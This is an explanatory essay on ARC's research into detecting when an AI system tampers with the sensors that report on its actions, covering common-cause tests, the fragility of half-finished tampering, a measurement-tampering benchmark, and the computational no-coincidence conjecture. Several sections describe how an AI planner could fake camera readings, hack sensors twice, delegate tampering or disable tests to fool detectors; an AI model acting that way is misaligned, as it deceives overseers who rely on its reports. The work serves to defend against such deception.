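- If a robber tampers with the sensors, the camera and the plate show the same readings without the diamond.

In the two honest cases, the diamond is the latest common cause of the readings, but in the tampering case it isn't. The detector should therefore check whether the readings agree because of the diamond, regardless of why the diamond is there.

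To achieve this, Christiano adds a constraint to his test. A sub-explanation must still account for at least 1 − ε of the agreement between camera and plate on the clean set, but it must now also separately explain the camera's reading and the plate's reading on the new input. Of the sub-explanations that qualify, the detector uses the one that explains the least of the agreement on the new input. It passes the input only if even that sub-explanation explains the agreement.

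When a clever defence saves the diamond, the sub-explanation has to include the defence, because nothing else explains the two sensor readings. It also has to include the link from the diamond to the agreement between the sensors, because that link explains the clean set. Together these explain why the sensors agree now, so the detector doesn't flag the input. When a robber tampers with both sensors, the sub-explanation has to include the tampering's effect on the camera's reading and its effect on the plate's. But it can leave out the link from tampering to the agreement between the sensors, because that link hardly mattered on the clean set. The agreement is then unexplained, so the detector flags the input.

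Xu gave Filan an example with five levers, each costing a dollar to pull. Pulling the first three builds a wall that stops a robber from taking the diamond, the fourth switches on one sensor, and the fifth switches on the other. A search for the cheapest way to switch on both sensors pulls the last two levers, for two dollars. A simple anomaly detector would flag this plan, but it would also flag the three-dollar wall if the AI system had never built one. Under the new rule, the wall explains why the diamond is there, and the diamond explains why both sensors are on. For the two-dollar plan, a sub-explanation can account for each sensor and leave out the rare case where both come on without a diamond.

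The rule should also fix the glider gun case. To explain why B fires, an argument has to establish that a glider has passed A and that its path is clear. To explain the clean set, it has to show that such a glider sets off both sensors. ARC hopes any argument that does both will cover a glider from a gun. It should not cover two separate gliders that hit A and B at the right times, or a glider that crashes after passing A while a new one forms nearby and heads for B. ARC also hopes the rule will accept a glider that reaches B only because machinery clears debris from its path, but this depends on exactly how the scientists specify a glider.

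### What agreement means in a single case

Xu admitted that it sounds absurd to accept that each sensor is on without accepting that both are on. The rule works only if an explanation can leave out this obvious step from "each" to "both". A correlation also describes many cases, whereas the detector has to judge one, so Xu replaced the correlation with the statement that both sensors are on. However, this makes the omitted step look even more like simple logic.

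A toy calculation shows how agreement in a single case might still make sense. Suppose the diamond is present in half of the clean cases, tampering occurs in one in 10,000, the two are independent, and their effects on each sensor add up. Let *s* be the difference between the diamond's presence (1 or 0) and its average, and let *t* be the same for tampering. Each sensor then differs from its own average by *s* + *t*. Multiplying the two differences gives a measure of agreement:

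(*s* + *t*)² = *s*² + 2*st* + *t*².

Over the clean set, *s*² averages 0.25, *t*² averages about 0.0001 and 2*st* averages 0. With ε at 0.1%, a sub-explanation has to keep *s*² but can drop *t*², which accounts for only 0.04% of the total. It can keep or drop 2*st*.

If a defence saves the diamond, *s* is 0.5 and *t* is almost 0. The agreement is 0.25, and *s*² explains almost all of it. If a thief takes the diamond and fakes both readings, *s* is −0.5 and *t* is almost 1. The agreement is again 0.25, but a sub-explanation that keeps 2*st* and drops *t*² predicts 0.25 − 1 = −0.75. This sub-explanation doesn't explain the sensors' agreement at all, so the detector flags the theft.

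Real predictors don't add up a few independent causes. ARC thinks it can define agreement on one example for cumulant propagation, a method that carries averages, variances and similar statistics through a computation step by step. ARC doesn't know whether the definition extends to other kinds of explanation. The calculation also shows that the clean set must include cases where the sensors correctly report that the diamond is absent. If the diamond were always there, both readings would be constant and there would be no correlation to explain.

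Even with a clear definition, it may be hard to choose the right common cause. A thief could leave a glass copy that weighs the same as the diamond. The camera and the plate would then agree because of one object on the pedestal, so the detector would also have to distinguish an object that naturally has the look and weight of a diamond from one that a thief made to match.

ARC applies this reasoning to strawberries, which people recognise by properties that usually occur together, such as colour, seeds and flavour. A laboratory imitation doesn't count as a strawberry, because its makers put the properties together. A strawberry picked by a robot should count, even if no robot picked one in the clean set. But ARC also expects the method to reject a strawberry from a plant grown with an artificially synthesised copy of a strawberry's genome. The plant grows in the normal way, but its genes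 occur together for a new reason. This is a false alarm for someone who just wants fruit. Looking further back for the reason that properties occur together exposes more fakes, but it also makes the detector flag more harmless ways of producing the real thing.

An AI system might also cause false alarms by improving the sensors. Filan imagined two people who watch the camera feeds, and an AI system that keeps them from getting sick or helps them concentrate. Their judgements might then agree more often, for a new but harmless reason. Xu suggested that people could make such improvements themselves, or make them gradually and retrain the detector. If they added a sixth camera to five old ones, the detector would ignore it until they had collected a new clean set with all six. This wouldn't work if they replaced every camera at once and could no longer check whether the people on screen were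 alive.

In 2022 Christiano mostly set the common-cause rule aside until ARC had a better account of explanations. He told Vaniver that he was more confident in the choice of research focus than in this particular strategy. He also said it was probably impossible to say much about new situations before solving the simpler problem that doesn't involve them.

### Half-finished tampering

ARC's later proposal relies on a different property of tampering. A half-finished attempt tends to make the sensors contradict each other, while a half-finished honest plan usually just fails. Suppose a thief will take the diamond unless the AI system both locks the door and closes a vent. A dishonest plan would instead feed a picture of the diamond to each of two cameras. The predictor forecasts what the cameras would show if the system carried out only part of each plan:

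| Actions kept | Honest plan: camera 1, camera 2 | Tampering plan: camera 1, camera 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both | diamond, diamond | diamond, diamond |
| Only the first | empty, empty | diamond, empty |
| Only the second | empty, empty | empty, diamond |
| Neither | empty, empty | empty, empty |

The full plans look the same, but only the tampering plan has parts that make the cameras disagree. This test doesn't require the honest plan to resemble anything in the clean set, so it could accept the nanobot rescue and still flag a hacked camera.

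*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) tests practical versions of both this idea and the common-cause rule. Each of its four datasets has several measurements that are supposed to show whether something happened. One dataset consists of short programs in which a robber and a protector act on a virtual vault, and three checks then look for a diamond. In one program, the robber replaces the diamond with an equally hard rock, which passes one check, and the protector has altered the other two so that they always report a diamond.

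To use the fragility of tampering, the researchers trained a probe on cases where the measurements contradicted each other, hoping it would also recognise successful tampering, where all the measurements agree. Another technique, exclusion fine-tuning, leaves some untrusted cases out of one part of the training so that the model's overall verdict might depend on the diamond rather than on signs of tampering at each sensor. Christiano helped devise both techniques.

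Four of the techniques the researchers tried beat simple baselines on the vault programs. On a set of stories about AI systems told to make a profit, the probe did best but was far from perfect, and exclusion fine-tuning did poorly. The probe also beat the baselines on a dataset about properties of texts, but neither it nor exclusion fine-tuning beat them on a dataset about whether computer programs were correct. The researchers thought these last two datasets were much less realistic because failed tampering leaves no strong evidence in them.

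The probe's advantage over ARC's proposal is that it learns from attempts that fail on their own, so nobody has to break a plan into parts. But it would have nothing to learn from if a planner never failed visibly. Roger and colleagues also didn't test it against a system that was trying to evade detection.

### Taking a plan apart

If the plan is in English, developers can delete half the sentences and see how the forecast changes. If it is in a language only the AI system can read, they can still delete pieces at random or add noise to the system's internal activity. The former ARC researcher considers such experiments very promising, but a plan that begins by installing ARC's power-cutting device would defeat deletions just as it defeats other alterations.

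One could avoid this by deleting parts of the explanation of why the plan works, instead of deleting actions. If the explanation says that one device will alter the first camera and another will alter the second, the test can drop the second step and keep the rest. The former ARC researcher knew of no method for doing this and didn't see why heuristic explanations would be especially suited to it. Part of the explanation for any successful defence is that gravity stays the same, and the researcher had no idea whether deleting this would make the forecast incoherent. It might well do so in the vault with a pressure plate, because the camera would still show a diamond while the plate registered no weight, and the detector would then flag an honest defence.

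Christiano's original test suggests a partial answer. It can't drop gravity from the explanation, because gravity helps to explain why the camera and the plate agree in the clean cases. Developers could restrict the fragility test in the same way, so that it deletes only the parts that aren't needed to explain the clean set. But they would again need a precise account of how much each part of an explanation contributes, which ARC doesn't have.

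The number of possible deletions is a less serious objection. A plan with 100 actions has about 10³⁰ subsets, so no detector can try them all, but the former ARC researcher thinks some efficient search would probably work. For example, suppose hacking each camera takes 50 separate steps, all of them necessary. If the test drops each action with 1.4% probability, each hack survives about half the time, so the cameras disagree in about half the trials. In the worst case, though, a breaker can design a plan whose revealing subsets are much harder to find.

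ARC again responds to delegated tampering by deleting from the explanation what the contractor will do to one camera. This is possible only if the predictor has worked out what the contractor will do to that camera.

### A robber who attacks the cameras

ARC has no reply to a case in which someone other than the AI system does the tampering. Suppose a robber tries to steal the diamond and feed both cameras a picture of it. The AI system guards the diamond and shields both cameras, so they keep showing the real diamond.

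With only the first camera's shield in place, the robber takes the diamond, the first camera correctly shows an empty pedestal, and the second shows the robber's picture. The cameras contradict each other, so the detector flags an honest plan. Keeping only the shield on the second camera has the same result. The other five ways of leaving something out produce matching footage, but a single contradiction is enough for the detector to flag the plan. The former ARC researcher calls this a somewhat serious shortcoming but worries more that nobody knows how to implement the proposal.

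Comparing each partial plan with doing nothing doesn't help. If the AI system does nothing against an ordinary thief, both cameras show an empty pedestal, and hacking one makes them disagree. If it does nothing against the robber who tampers, both cameras falsely show the diamond in place, and shielding one also makes them disagree. The hack makes a camera wrong and the shield makes one right, but telling these apart is the problem the detector was meant to solve.

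The detector could instead delete only one action at a time. The honest defence would pass the test, because the cameras still agree when any one of its three actions is missing. The simple two-camera hack would fail the test. But a breaker could have the AI system hack each camera twice, by independent methods, so that removing any one action changes nothing.

The common-cause rule may have trouble with this robber too. Each camera now shows the diamond partly because its own shield held. If nobody attacked the cameras in the clean set, a sub-explanation can assume that the two shields never hold at once and still explain that set equally well. It could then explain each picture separately but not why they agree, as happens when someone has faked both.

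## Surprising behaviour that may have no short explanation

The cases so far assume that the detector starts from an explanation of why the diamond normally appears on camera. If no such explanation exists, Christiano's test fails at its first step. ARC expects one to exist because it believes that when something very surprising happens in a computation, there is a reason for it.

### Coincidences and reasons

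The mathematician Timothy Gowers calls a similar idea the no-coincidence principle: every apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. For example, mathematicians believe that each digit makes up a tenth of the decimal expansion of π, though nobody has proved it. If 3 made up 11% of the digits, there would have to be a reason, and nobody has seen any sign of one.

The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle*, a 2025 post by Eric Neyman, mentions a strange pattern that turned out to have an explanation. Primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 usually outnumber those that leave 1. The squares of odd primes all leave 1, and the two groups balance only if those squares are also counted, at half weight, so fewer primes leave 1. This argument is heuristic. The known proof assumes strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis, and Alpöge and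 Claude's proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis establishes only part of what that proof assumes.

Some facts need no explanation beyond chance. SHA-256 is a standard function that scrambles data into 256 bits. Christiano and colleagues estimate a chance of 1 − 1/*e*, about 63%, that some 256-bit input gives an output of all zeros. If none does, the only explanation may be a check of all 2²⁵⁶ inputs, but an outcome with a 37% chance is not surprising enough to need a shorter one.

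A reader of Neyman's post objected that most mathematical truths have no short explanation. A program may stop after exactly 100 steps for no further reason, and mathematicians may find reasons so often only because they study well-behaved objects. ARC replies by comparing how unlikely a coincidence is with the number of places where it could have occurred. For example, ten bits can encode 1,024 different statements. If each has a 1% chance of being true, about ten will be true by chance, and those ten need no explanation. ARC's principle covers only coincidences so unlikely that we wouldn't expect even one by chance among all the places it could have occurred. This makes the principle more precise, but most of the evidence for it still comes from objects that mathematicians chose to study.

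Suppose a predictor's forecasts for two cameras agree far more often than they should, purely through luck in its weights. The only complete explanation would be a list of inputs with the forecast for each. If a detector used this list, each entry would be a separate mechanism worth less than ε, so the detector would flag everything, as it did with the thousand small reasons. If it instead accepted "the cameras usually agree" as a reason, it would also pass a pair of hacked cameras.

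### A conjecture about circuits

Neyman's post turns the principle into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits. Every gate in such a circuit gives different outputs for different inputs, so one can always recover the circuit's input from its output. Let *C* be a reversible circuit with 3*n* input and 3*n* output bits. It has property *P* if no input ending in *n* zeros gives an output ending in *n* zeros.

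According to the computational no-coincidence conjecture, there is an algorithm *V*, the verifier, that takes a circuit *C* and an advice string π. It runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of its input. It also meets two conditions:

1. For every *C* with property *P*, there is a π of length polynomial in the size of *C* such that *V*(*C*, π) = 1.
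2. For 99% of random reversible circuits *C*, there is no such π.

A random circuit here could have *n*² layers of *n* gates each. Every gate applies one of the 8! = 40,320 reversible functions on three bits to three randomly chosen wires.

With *n* = 10, there are 2²⁰ inputs that end in ten zeros, or about a million. If the circuit acts like a random shuffle of all 30-bit strings, each of them has a chance of 2⁻¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, of giving an output that ends in ten zeros. On average 1,024 of them will do so. The probability that none does is

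(1 − 2⁻¹⁰)^(2²⁰) ≈ *e*⁻¹⁰²⁴,

which is about 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵. For general *n*, it is about *e* to the power −2ⁿ.

At *n* = 10, some circuits could still have property *P* by chance, because there are more than 10⁴⁶⁰⁰ circuits of this design. At *n* = 20, there are fewer than 10⁷⁰⁰⁰⁰ circuits, and each has about a 1 in 10⁴⁵⁵⁰⁰⁰ chance of having the property, so not even one should have it by chance. But some do, including a circuit that flips every bit, so that an input ending in zeros gives an output ending in ones. ARC expects any large circuit with property *P* to have some special structure, as this one does, and expects that the advice can point it out.

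The verifier may accept some circuits that lack *P*. Suppose a circuit leaves its first *n* bits unchanged and scrambles the rest without any discernible structure. Only 2ⁿ settings of the scrambled bits matter, and each has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of violating *P*, so the circuit has *P* with probability about 1/*e*, or 37%. The verifier has to accept the circuits of this kind that have *P*. It will also accept those that lack *P*, because the advice can point only to the unchanged bits. This does little harm, because very few random circuits leave so many bits unchanged.

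### Why the circuits are reversible and the figure is 99%

ARC's first version used ordinary circuits with one output bit, and the coincidence was a circuit outputting 1 on every input. This version failed for two reasons. Deep random circuits of some natural kinds mostly give the same output whatever the input, so a constant output isn't surprising. Even with a better choice of random circuits, a verifier could ignore the advice and try the circuit on a few inputs, because a circuit that behaved like a random function would almost certainly output a 0 within 20 tries.

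The second version used circuits that turn 2*n* bits into *n* bits, and the coincidence was that the output is never all zeros. An ordinary circuit would give all zeros on about one input in 2ⁿ, which is too rare to find by sampling. The problem with deep random circuits remained, but reversible gates seem to solve it because they never lose information. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) post says that some clever form of sampling might defeat this version too, and that ARC would then revise it, so refuting one version would not refute the informal belief.

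Raising 99% to 100% would turn the conjecture into the claim that NP = coNP. A yes-or-no question is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, and in coNP if every "no" answer does. Whether a circuit has property *P* is a coNP question, because a single input that ends in *n* zeros, and whose output also ends in *n* zeros, proves that the answer is "no".

Deciding whether a circuit has *P* is also as hard as any question in coNP. Given any circuit *D* with *n* input bits and one output bit, one can build a reversible circuit that splits its input into three blocks *x*, *y* and *z*, leaves *x* and *y* alone, and flips every bit of *z* unless *D*(*x*) = 1. If *z* starts as all zeros, it stays all zeros exactly when *D*(*x*) = 1. The new circuit therefore has *P* exactly when *D* never outputs 1. If the verifier had to reject every circuit without *P*,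 its advice would be a short proof that *D* never outputs 1. Every coNP question would then have short proofs for "yes" as well as "no".

Most complexity theorists and ARC doubt that NP = coNP. Requiring only 99% makes verification much easier, because the verifier only needs some sign that the circuit isn't random. For instance, it could accept every circuit with an unusual mixture of gates without working out whether the circuit has *P*.

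### What could refute the conjecture

No single circuit can refute the conjecture, because the verifier could have that circuit on a built-in list. The breaker has to show that every verifier that rejects 99% of random circuits also fails on some circuits with *P*, whatever the polynomial limit on the advice length. A recipe for ever larger circuits, with a proof that they all have *P*, would not work either, because the proof could serve as the advice. The breaker would therefore have to show that such circuits exist without giving a family that provably has *P*.

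Such a disproof would show that NP and coNP differ, and so settle the open P versus NP problem. Proving the conjecture may be no easier. ARC thinks that if the conjecture is true, it probably can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because a proof would have to rule out any circuit having *P* by luck.

For now, the evidence has to come from examples. In ARC's experiments, small circuits with property *P* had obvious structure that explained it. This is only weak evidence, because the conjecture is about large circuits, whose structure might be far harder to describe.

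### Triangles, stricter verifiers and random networks

Before turning to circuits, ARC tested the principle on random graphs with three groups of *n* points, where each pair of points from different groups is joined with a probability of about 1/√*n*. With 10,000 points in each group and a probability of 1%, there are about a million triangles on average, with a standard deviation of about 2,000. ARC treats a count well above *n*^1.75, which is ten million here, as an outrageous coincidence. The principle is true in this setting because a verifier with suitable advice can recognise every large graph with so many triangles while almost never accepting a random graph. The verifier runs in time proportional to the number of edges, which is too little to count the triangles directly. Similar results hold for longer cycles and for permanents, which resemble determinants. ARC concluded that these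 settings were too simple to be interesting.

A reader later showed that the choice of 99% may not matter much. Suppose the verifier wrongly accepts 1% of the circuits that lack *P*. Whether it wrongly accepts a given circuit is an NP question, because the advice that led the verifier to accept and an input that shows the circuit lacks *P* together form a short proof. One can therefore translate any circuit into a second one that lacks *P* exactly when the verifier wrongly accepts the first. A stricter verifier would accept a circuit only if the original verifier accepts both circuits.

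Every circuit with *P* still passes. If the second check catches at least a fixed share of the remaining errors, repeating the process can make the error rate as small as we like. If each round catches 10%, 22 rounds would reduce the rate from 1% to about 0.1%. The fixed share is an unproved assumption, and the length of the advice may grow steeply with each round. But anyone who accepts the assumption and doubts the stricter conjecture must also doubt the original.

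Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, replace the circuits with random neural networks, which are closer to what ARC cares about. They show when a very wide network gives nearly independent outputs on different inputs. Its activation function, which each neuron applies to its input, must be nonlinear and average zero on normally distributed numbers. With tanh, the correlation between the network's responses to two inputs shrinks towards 0 from layer to layer. With the common ReLU function, it grows towards 1, but subtracting 1/√(2π) from ReLU corrects this.

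Dunbar and Aaronson's coincidence is that no input of *n* values, each 1 or −1, gives an all-negative output. As stated, this isn't rare enough. There are 2ⁿ such inputs, and for each the chance that all *n* outputs are negative is 2⁻ⁿ. If the outputs are close to independent, about 37% of random networks have the property by luck, and no verifier can accept all of those and still reject 99% of networks. The property would be rare if it concerned only half of the outputs. Dunbar and Aaronson take no position on whether their version is true, and they note that the form of independence they proved is weaker than the one known for reversible circuits.

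### Hadamard matrices

An old problem in mathematics may provide a counterexample to the informal principle. A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. The number of rows, called the order, must be 1, 2 or a multiple of 4. The Hadamard conjecture is that such a matrix exists for every multiple of 4.

The presumption of independence suggests that no large Hadamard matrices should exist. Two random rows of length 668 agree in exactly half of their positions about one time in 32. A 668 × 668 grid has 222,778 pairs of rows, and there are 2⁴⁴⁶²²⁴ possible grids. If the pairs were independent, the expected number of Hadamard matrices of this size would be about 10⁻²⁰²⁰⁰⁰.

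Known constructions show that this estimate is wrong for many orders. *Smallest unsolved instance of the Hadamard conjecture* lists Sylvester's, which covers every power of 2, and Paley's, which covers orders such as *q* + 1, where *q* is a power of a prime with remainder 3 when divided by 4. But no known reason explains why a Hadamard matrix should exist for every multiple of 4. If the conjecture is true and there is no such reason, it holds because of infinitely many very unlikely coincidences.

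Until August 2026, 668 was the smallest order for which no Hadamard matrix was known. That month Alpöge, working with others and with Claude, posted matrices of order 668 and of every other unsettled order up to 2,000. Nechita (2026), in *New Hadamard matrices*, notes that anyone can check them with a few lines of code, but that the group posted them without explaining how it found them. The matrices extend the pattern, but they don't prove the general conjecture or explain why it would hold.

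A rough count gives some reason to expect matrices at these orders. A template called the Goethals–Seidel array builds a matrix of order 4*m* from four sequences of *m* signs. For order 668, there are 668 signs to choose and 83 equations to satisfy, each holding by chance about one time in 16. If we treat the equations as independent, we should expect about 10¹⁰⁰ solutions. But the same estimate drops below one at orders above roughly 170,000, so it can't explain the full conjecture.

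A pattern that has held for no reason may eventually fail. Williamson's template is similar but requires the sequences to be symmetric, and mathematicians once conjectured that it works for every *m*. The University of Waterloo's *MathCheck2 scripts to discover Hadamard matrices* page records a computer check that it fails for *m* = 35. If the Hadamard conjecture also fails at some large order, it doesn't count against the principle. It does so only if it is true for no reason, and then nobody could expect to prove it. So the case gives grounds for doubting the principle but probably can't settle whether it is true.

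Two theorems give milder grounds for doubt. The sum in the Basel problem, 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …, equals π²/6, although nothing in it seems to involve a circle. By Jacobi's four-square theorem, the number of ways to write *n* as a sum of four squares, counting order and signs, is eight times the sum of the divisors of *n* that are not multiples of 4. For *n* = 5, this gives 8 × (1 + 5) = 48. A heuristic count that treats different primes as independent gives this formula exactly, though one would expect only an approximation.

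*Hard Proofs and Good Reasons* (2024) describes Gowers's distinction between coincidences, which are unlikely on probabilistic grounds, and miracles, which defy more general expectations. The Basel result and Jacobi's theorem look more like miracles, and both have reasons. Euler solved the Basel problem by factoring the sine function as if it were a polynomial, a heuristic argument that was later made rigorous. In Jacobi's theorem, both sides of the formula belong to a two-dimensional family of functions, so they agree everywhere if they agree in two places. Christiano and colleagues want heuristic arguments to be at least as expressive as proofs, so a proof would count as an explanation.

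AI systems produced many new proofs in 2026. In October, OpenAI published solutions or partial solutions to 372 of about 4,000 open problems it had given an unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 78 counterexamples among these results and describes most of the others as general proofs. This fits the view that mathematical patterns have reasons. But mathematicians had already chosen these problems as worth solving, and the thousands that the model failed to solve are not evidence either way.

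In an overview for the Alignment Research Center, Winer estimates how many numbers below 2³⁰ have an even number of prime factors by treating the numbers as independent coin flips. Winer notes that this independence is unproved but would follow from the Riemann hypothesis.

### Matching random sampling

ARC hasn't worked directly on the circuit conjecture for some time. Its current version of the claim is the matching sampling principle, which concerns estimates of a network's average output. One can always estimate this average by running the network on random inputs. The principle is that an estimator that uses the network's structure can be at least as accurate in the same time.

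Let *M* be a type of network with parameters θ, which takes a context *c* and an input *x* and outputs a number. Neyman and colleagues conjecture that for every *M* there is an estimator *G*, and for every θ there is an explanation π at most a constant factor longer than θ, with the following properties for every tolerance ε:

- *G* takes about as long as running the network on 1/ε² random inputs.
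- On average over random contexts, its squared error is no more than sampling would give:
  E_*c*[(*G* − E_*x*[*M*(*c*, *x*)])²] ≤ ε² · E_*c*[Var_*x*(*M*(*c*, *x*))].
- *G* is mechanistic.

The context is there to prevent cheating. Without it, π could simply contain the answer.

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but the main idea is that the estimator never extrapolates from observed cases to unseen ones. Suppose a simple argument suggests that a network's average output over 2ⁿ possible inputs is 0, but the network outputs 1 on each of 100 test inputs. Sampling would estimate an average of 1. A mechanistic estimator with no further explanation would give 100/2ⁿ, using the observed output of 1 for the 100 test inputs and keeping the estimated average of 0 for the rest.

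This version allows for some coincidences. Suppose a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 on 49% of inputs when a simple argument predicts 50%. Detecting the difference by sampling takes about 10,000 inputs. The difference might arise because parts of the circuit share inputs and so are correlated, which an explanation can point out. Or the output might depend only on the first ten bits, and the circuit happens to output 1 on 49% of their 1,024 settings. The explanation then only has to say which bits matter, and the estimator can check the 1,024 settings itself.

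Researchers can test the principle by comparing an estimator's error with that of sampling, in theory or by experiment. The results are good for random networks. In June 2026 Winer described an algorithm that estimates the mean output of multilayer perceptrons (networks made of simple stacked layers) more efficiently than sampling, on average over random weights. It uses cumulant propagation to carry statistics from layer to layer. Neyman and colleagues report methods that match sampling for several other random problems, including the permanent of a matrix of random signs.

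But a random network has learned nothing, so π is empty in these problems. They don't test whether learned behaviour has a short explanation.

ARC has only partial results for trained networks. It has studied a two-layer network in which training changes only the second layer. Cumulant propagation doesn't work here in the worst case, because the complicated statistics it discards may be the largest. ARC plans to put the statistics it needs into π, but it must then approximate an infinite sum, which it can do by brute force only if the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input. Winer writes that ARC doesn't fully understand any nontrivial case in which it has to find structure and use it to correct an estimate, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

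Training may also produce an unusual result by luck, with no structural reason for it. Neyman and colleagues imagine a training algorithm that tries random settings until it finds one with an unusually high average output. Someone who watched the training could report that the algorithm had selected a lucky setting, but couldn't give a short explanation that others could check. An estimator can still use the report to correct its estimate of the average. The report would be of little use to a detector, because it doesn't describe how any particular output arises.

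In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano bases his confidence that explanations exist on the record of mathematics and physics. Experiments with simulated billiard balls or search algorithms often give surprising results at first, but in essentially every case people have eventually understood the results well enough to roughly predict them. He thinks neural networks differ from such systems only in being much more complex.

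He also admits that nobody can do the same for a modern language model. If someone gives GPT-5.6 random maths problems, the only way to find out how often it succeeds is to run it. ARC can't yet explain even the simplest trained networks to its own standard, and Christiano says that explaining the ones in AlgZoo, a collection of very small networks, would be a huge milestone. The record in mathematics is a good reason to expect explanations for many surprising patterns, but a weaker reason to expect them for everything a network learns, since training selects for performance and not for patterns that people find interesting.

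### From an explained circuit to a detector

Even if the circuit conjecture is true, the advice may be useless to a detector. Neyman concedes in the post that a verifier might work with advice that can't naturally be interpreted as describing the circuit's structure. Christiano's test needs an explanation made of mechanisms that it can keep or drop one at a time. Advice without that interpretation may have no such parts, even if the verifier accepts it.

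The conjecture also allows the advice to be any polynomial length. For a model with a trillion parameters, advice as long as the square of its size would be far too long to store. ARC suspects that advice only slightly longer than the circuit would be enough, but this is an additional claim. The conjecture covers one property of circuits that run on strings of bits, while a predictor also contains facts about the world learned from data. The conjecture also doesn't provide a way to find the advice.

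The matching sampling principle limits the length of the explanation, and in one version an algorithm finds the explanation during training. But the principle still concerns averages, whereas a detector has to judge one input at a time. For example, the density of the primes explains very accurately how often random numbers pass the Fermat test, but it doesn't show whether a particular large number passed because it is prime.

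## Explanations that exist but cannot be found

Even if a predictor's behaviour has a short explanation, a developer still has to find it, and the Alignment Research Center (ARC) plan requires the search to take about as much compute as training the predictor. In ARC's post on explaining model behaviour, Christiano says this step is most likely the main technical risk, because he has no simple story for why it should be possible.

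Christiano argues that finding these explanations is a modest goal. Suppose researchers found a single neuron that represented the model's belief that a person is in front of the camera. Finding it would be the hard part of explaining why faces appear in the forecast, and the neuron would also distinguish a real face from a picture held up to the lens. Christiano doesn't expect the belief to sit in one neuron, but he thinks the same holds however the model encodes it. ARC's explanations don't have to make sense to people, so finding them may well be easier than what many interpretability researchers attempt. If finding them is intractable, those researchers probably face the same obstacle.

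### Is the explanation smaller than the model?

The simplest hope is that an explanation has no more parameters than the model. If developers could find the model by trying random settings, they could find the explanation the same way in no more time. Real training improves a model in small steps, so the comparison has to hold at each step. Suppose each improvement takes about a million random tries, or 20 bits of search. Updating the explanation takes about as many tries if it also needs 20 bits, but a million times more if it needs 40. Christiano thinks an argument that works for this kind of search would plausibly extend to gradient descent, which developers use in practice. But a computer can run either search only if it can score each attempt, and to score explanations ARC needs a formal definition of an explanation.

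The Game of Life is a counterexample to the simple hope. Its rules fit into perhaps 200 bits, but a correlation between two sensors might depend on a particular pattern of 250 cells. There are 2⁵⁰ (about a quadrillion) times as many such patterns as 200-bit rules. The gap has no upper limit, because patterns can be larger while the rules stay the same.

Christiano replies that nobody has to search blindly through the patterns. Gliders explain a large correlation only because they often turn up in random grids. At the rate in ARC's example, a starting grid of a million cells contains about 40 of them. Someone who uses as much computation looking through random grids as the model uses simulating them will come across gliders just as quickly. The same goes for the larger pattern, which can cause a noticeable correlation only if it appears often enough. Christiano conjectures that finding an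 explanation never takes much more computation than finding the model and running it.

This reply fails when the explanation is not something that happens during a run. Running the Fermat test on a million numbers shows which ones pass, but Fermat's little theorem, which explains why primes pass, doesn't appear in any run. The reply also works only if the searcher recognises the pattern. A glider is fairly easy to recognise on a visible grid, but a network's equivalent might be spread over thousands of numbers.

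In 2026 Christiano described the target size more precisely in comments on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, the first of the former ARC researcher's three posts. For a network with a trillion parameters, ARC hopes for one explanation of roughly a trillion parameters that helps answer any typical question about the network. A very specific question may need extra advice roughly as long as the question itself. The explanation doesn't have to list unstructured details, because the estimator that uses it can work those out with more computation. Developers would then need to search only once for each network, but the explanation they find would have to cover all the structure the network has learned.

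### Programs that hide how they work

Cryptography supplies a harder case. An indistinguishability obfuscator is an efficient randomised procedure that rewrites a circuit *C* as a new circuit *O*(*C*), with two properties:

1. *O*(*C*) gives the same output as *C* on every input.
2. If *C*₁ and *C*₂ have the same size and give the same output on every input, no observer limited to polynomial time can tell *O*(*C*₁) from *O*(*C*₂) noticeably better than by guessing.

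Suppose one predictor works out where the diamond is and then draws the footage, while another of the same size makes the same predictions through a computation that nobody can follow. After obfuscation, no efficient observer can tell which is which. No efficient procedure can therefore recover the original program from the weights, because it would return a different program in each case and so tell the two apart.

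The definition is weaker than requiring that observers learn nothing except the outputs, which cryptographers have proved impossible for some programs. It also doesn't directly rule out finding another adequate explanation. But in the Alignment Research Center's 2026 overview, Winer concludes that if someone could obfuscate a model's weights this way, standard mechanistic analysis "would be hopeless in the worst case".

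The obfuscated predictor may still have a short explanation, consisting of the original program, an explanation of that program and the random numbers the obfuscator used. Anyone who has these can rerun the obfuscator and check that the result matches. The case is therefore compatible with ARC's no-coincidence conjecture and challenges only the premise that developers can find the explanation.

Jain, Lin and Sahai (2021) proved that such obfuscators exist for all circuits of polynomial size if four problems are hard enough:

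- solving linear equations modulo a prime when every equation is slightly off (learning with errors);
- solving such equations when a small share of them are completely wrong (learning parity with noise);
- telling random bits from the output of a generator that stretches a short random string into a longer one, where each output bit depends on only a fixed number of input bits;
- recognising a hidden linear relation between exponents in certain algebraic groups (the decision linear problem).

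A later thesis, *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Studied Assumptions*, gives a version that doesn't need the first assumption. Nobody has proved any of the four assumptions, and proving any one would also show that P and NP differ. A large quantum computer could solve the last problem, so these results apply to observers with ordinary computers. According to Winer, most cryptographers believe that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible.

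### Recording the structure during training

An obfuscator starts from a readable program, so anyone who watched it work would know what the scrambled version does. ARC's reply applies the same idea to neural networks. Winer proposes monitoring training and recording each piece of structure as training adds it to the weights. Any fact the model learned would then also be in the explanation. If the model knew, but people didn't, that a chemical that improves refrigerators would ruin the ozone layer, an estimate of the harm the model might do would reflect this. Winer thinks that extracting every such fact from a finished model would be completely infeasible, but that doing so from the training process is probably possible.

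In one sense, a short record of training always exists. AlphaZero learned board games without a training set, so its training program and random seed determine all its weights. But using that record directly means repeating the training. Winer suggests that the explanation might instead be a series of programs, each longer than the last but faster to run.

Recording has to begin at the first training step. The former ARC researcher imagines ARC taking a finished method to a company that no longer trains models from scratch and only refines a base model from 2024. As the researcher understood it, this could be fatal to the plan, and ARC might have to ask the company to train a new model. The method would then be useless for existing models, including any that a competitor has released.

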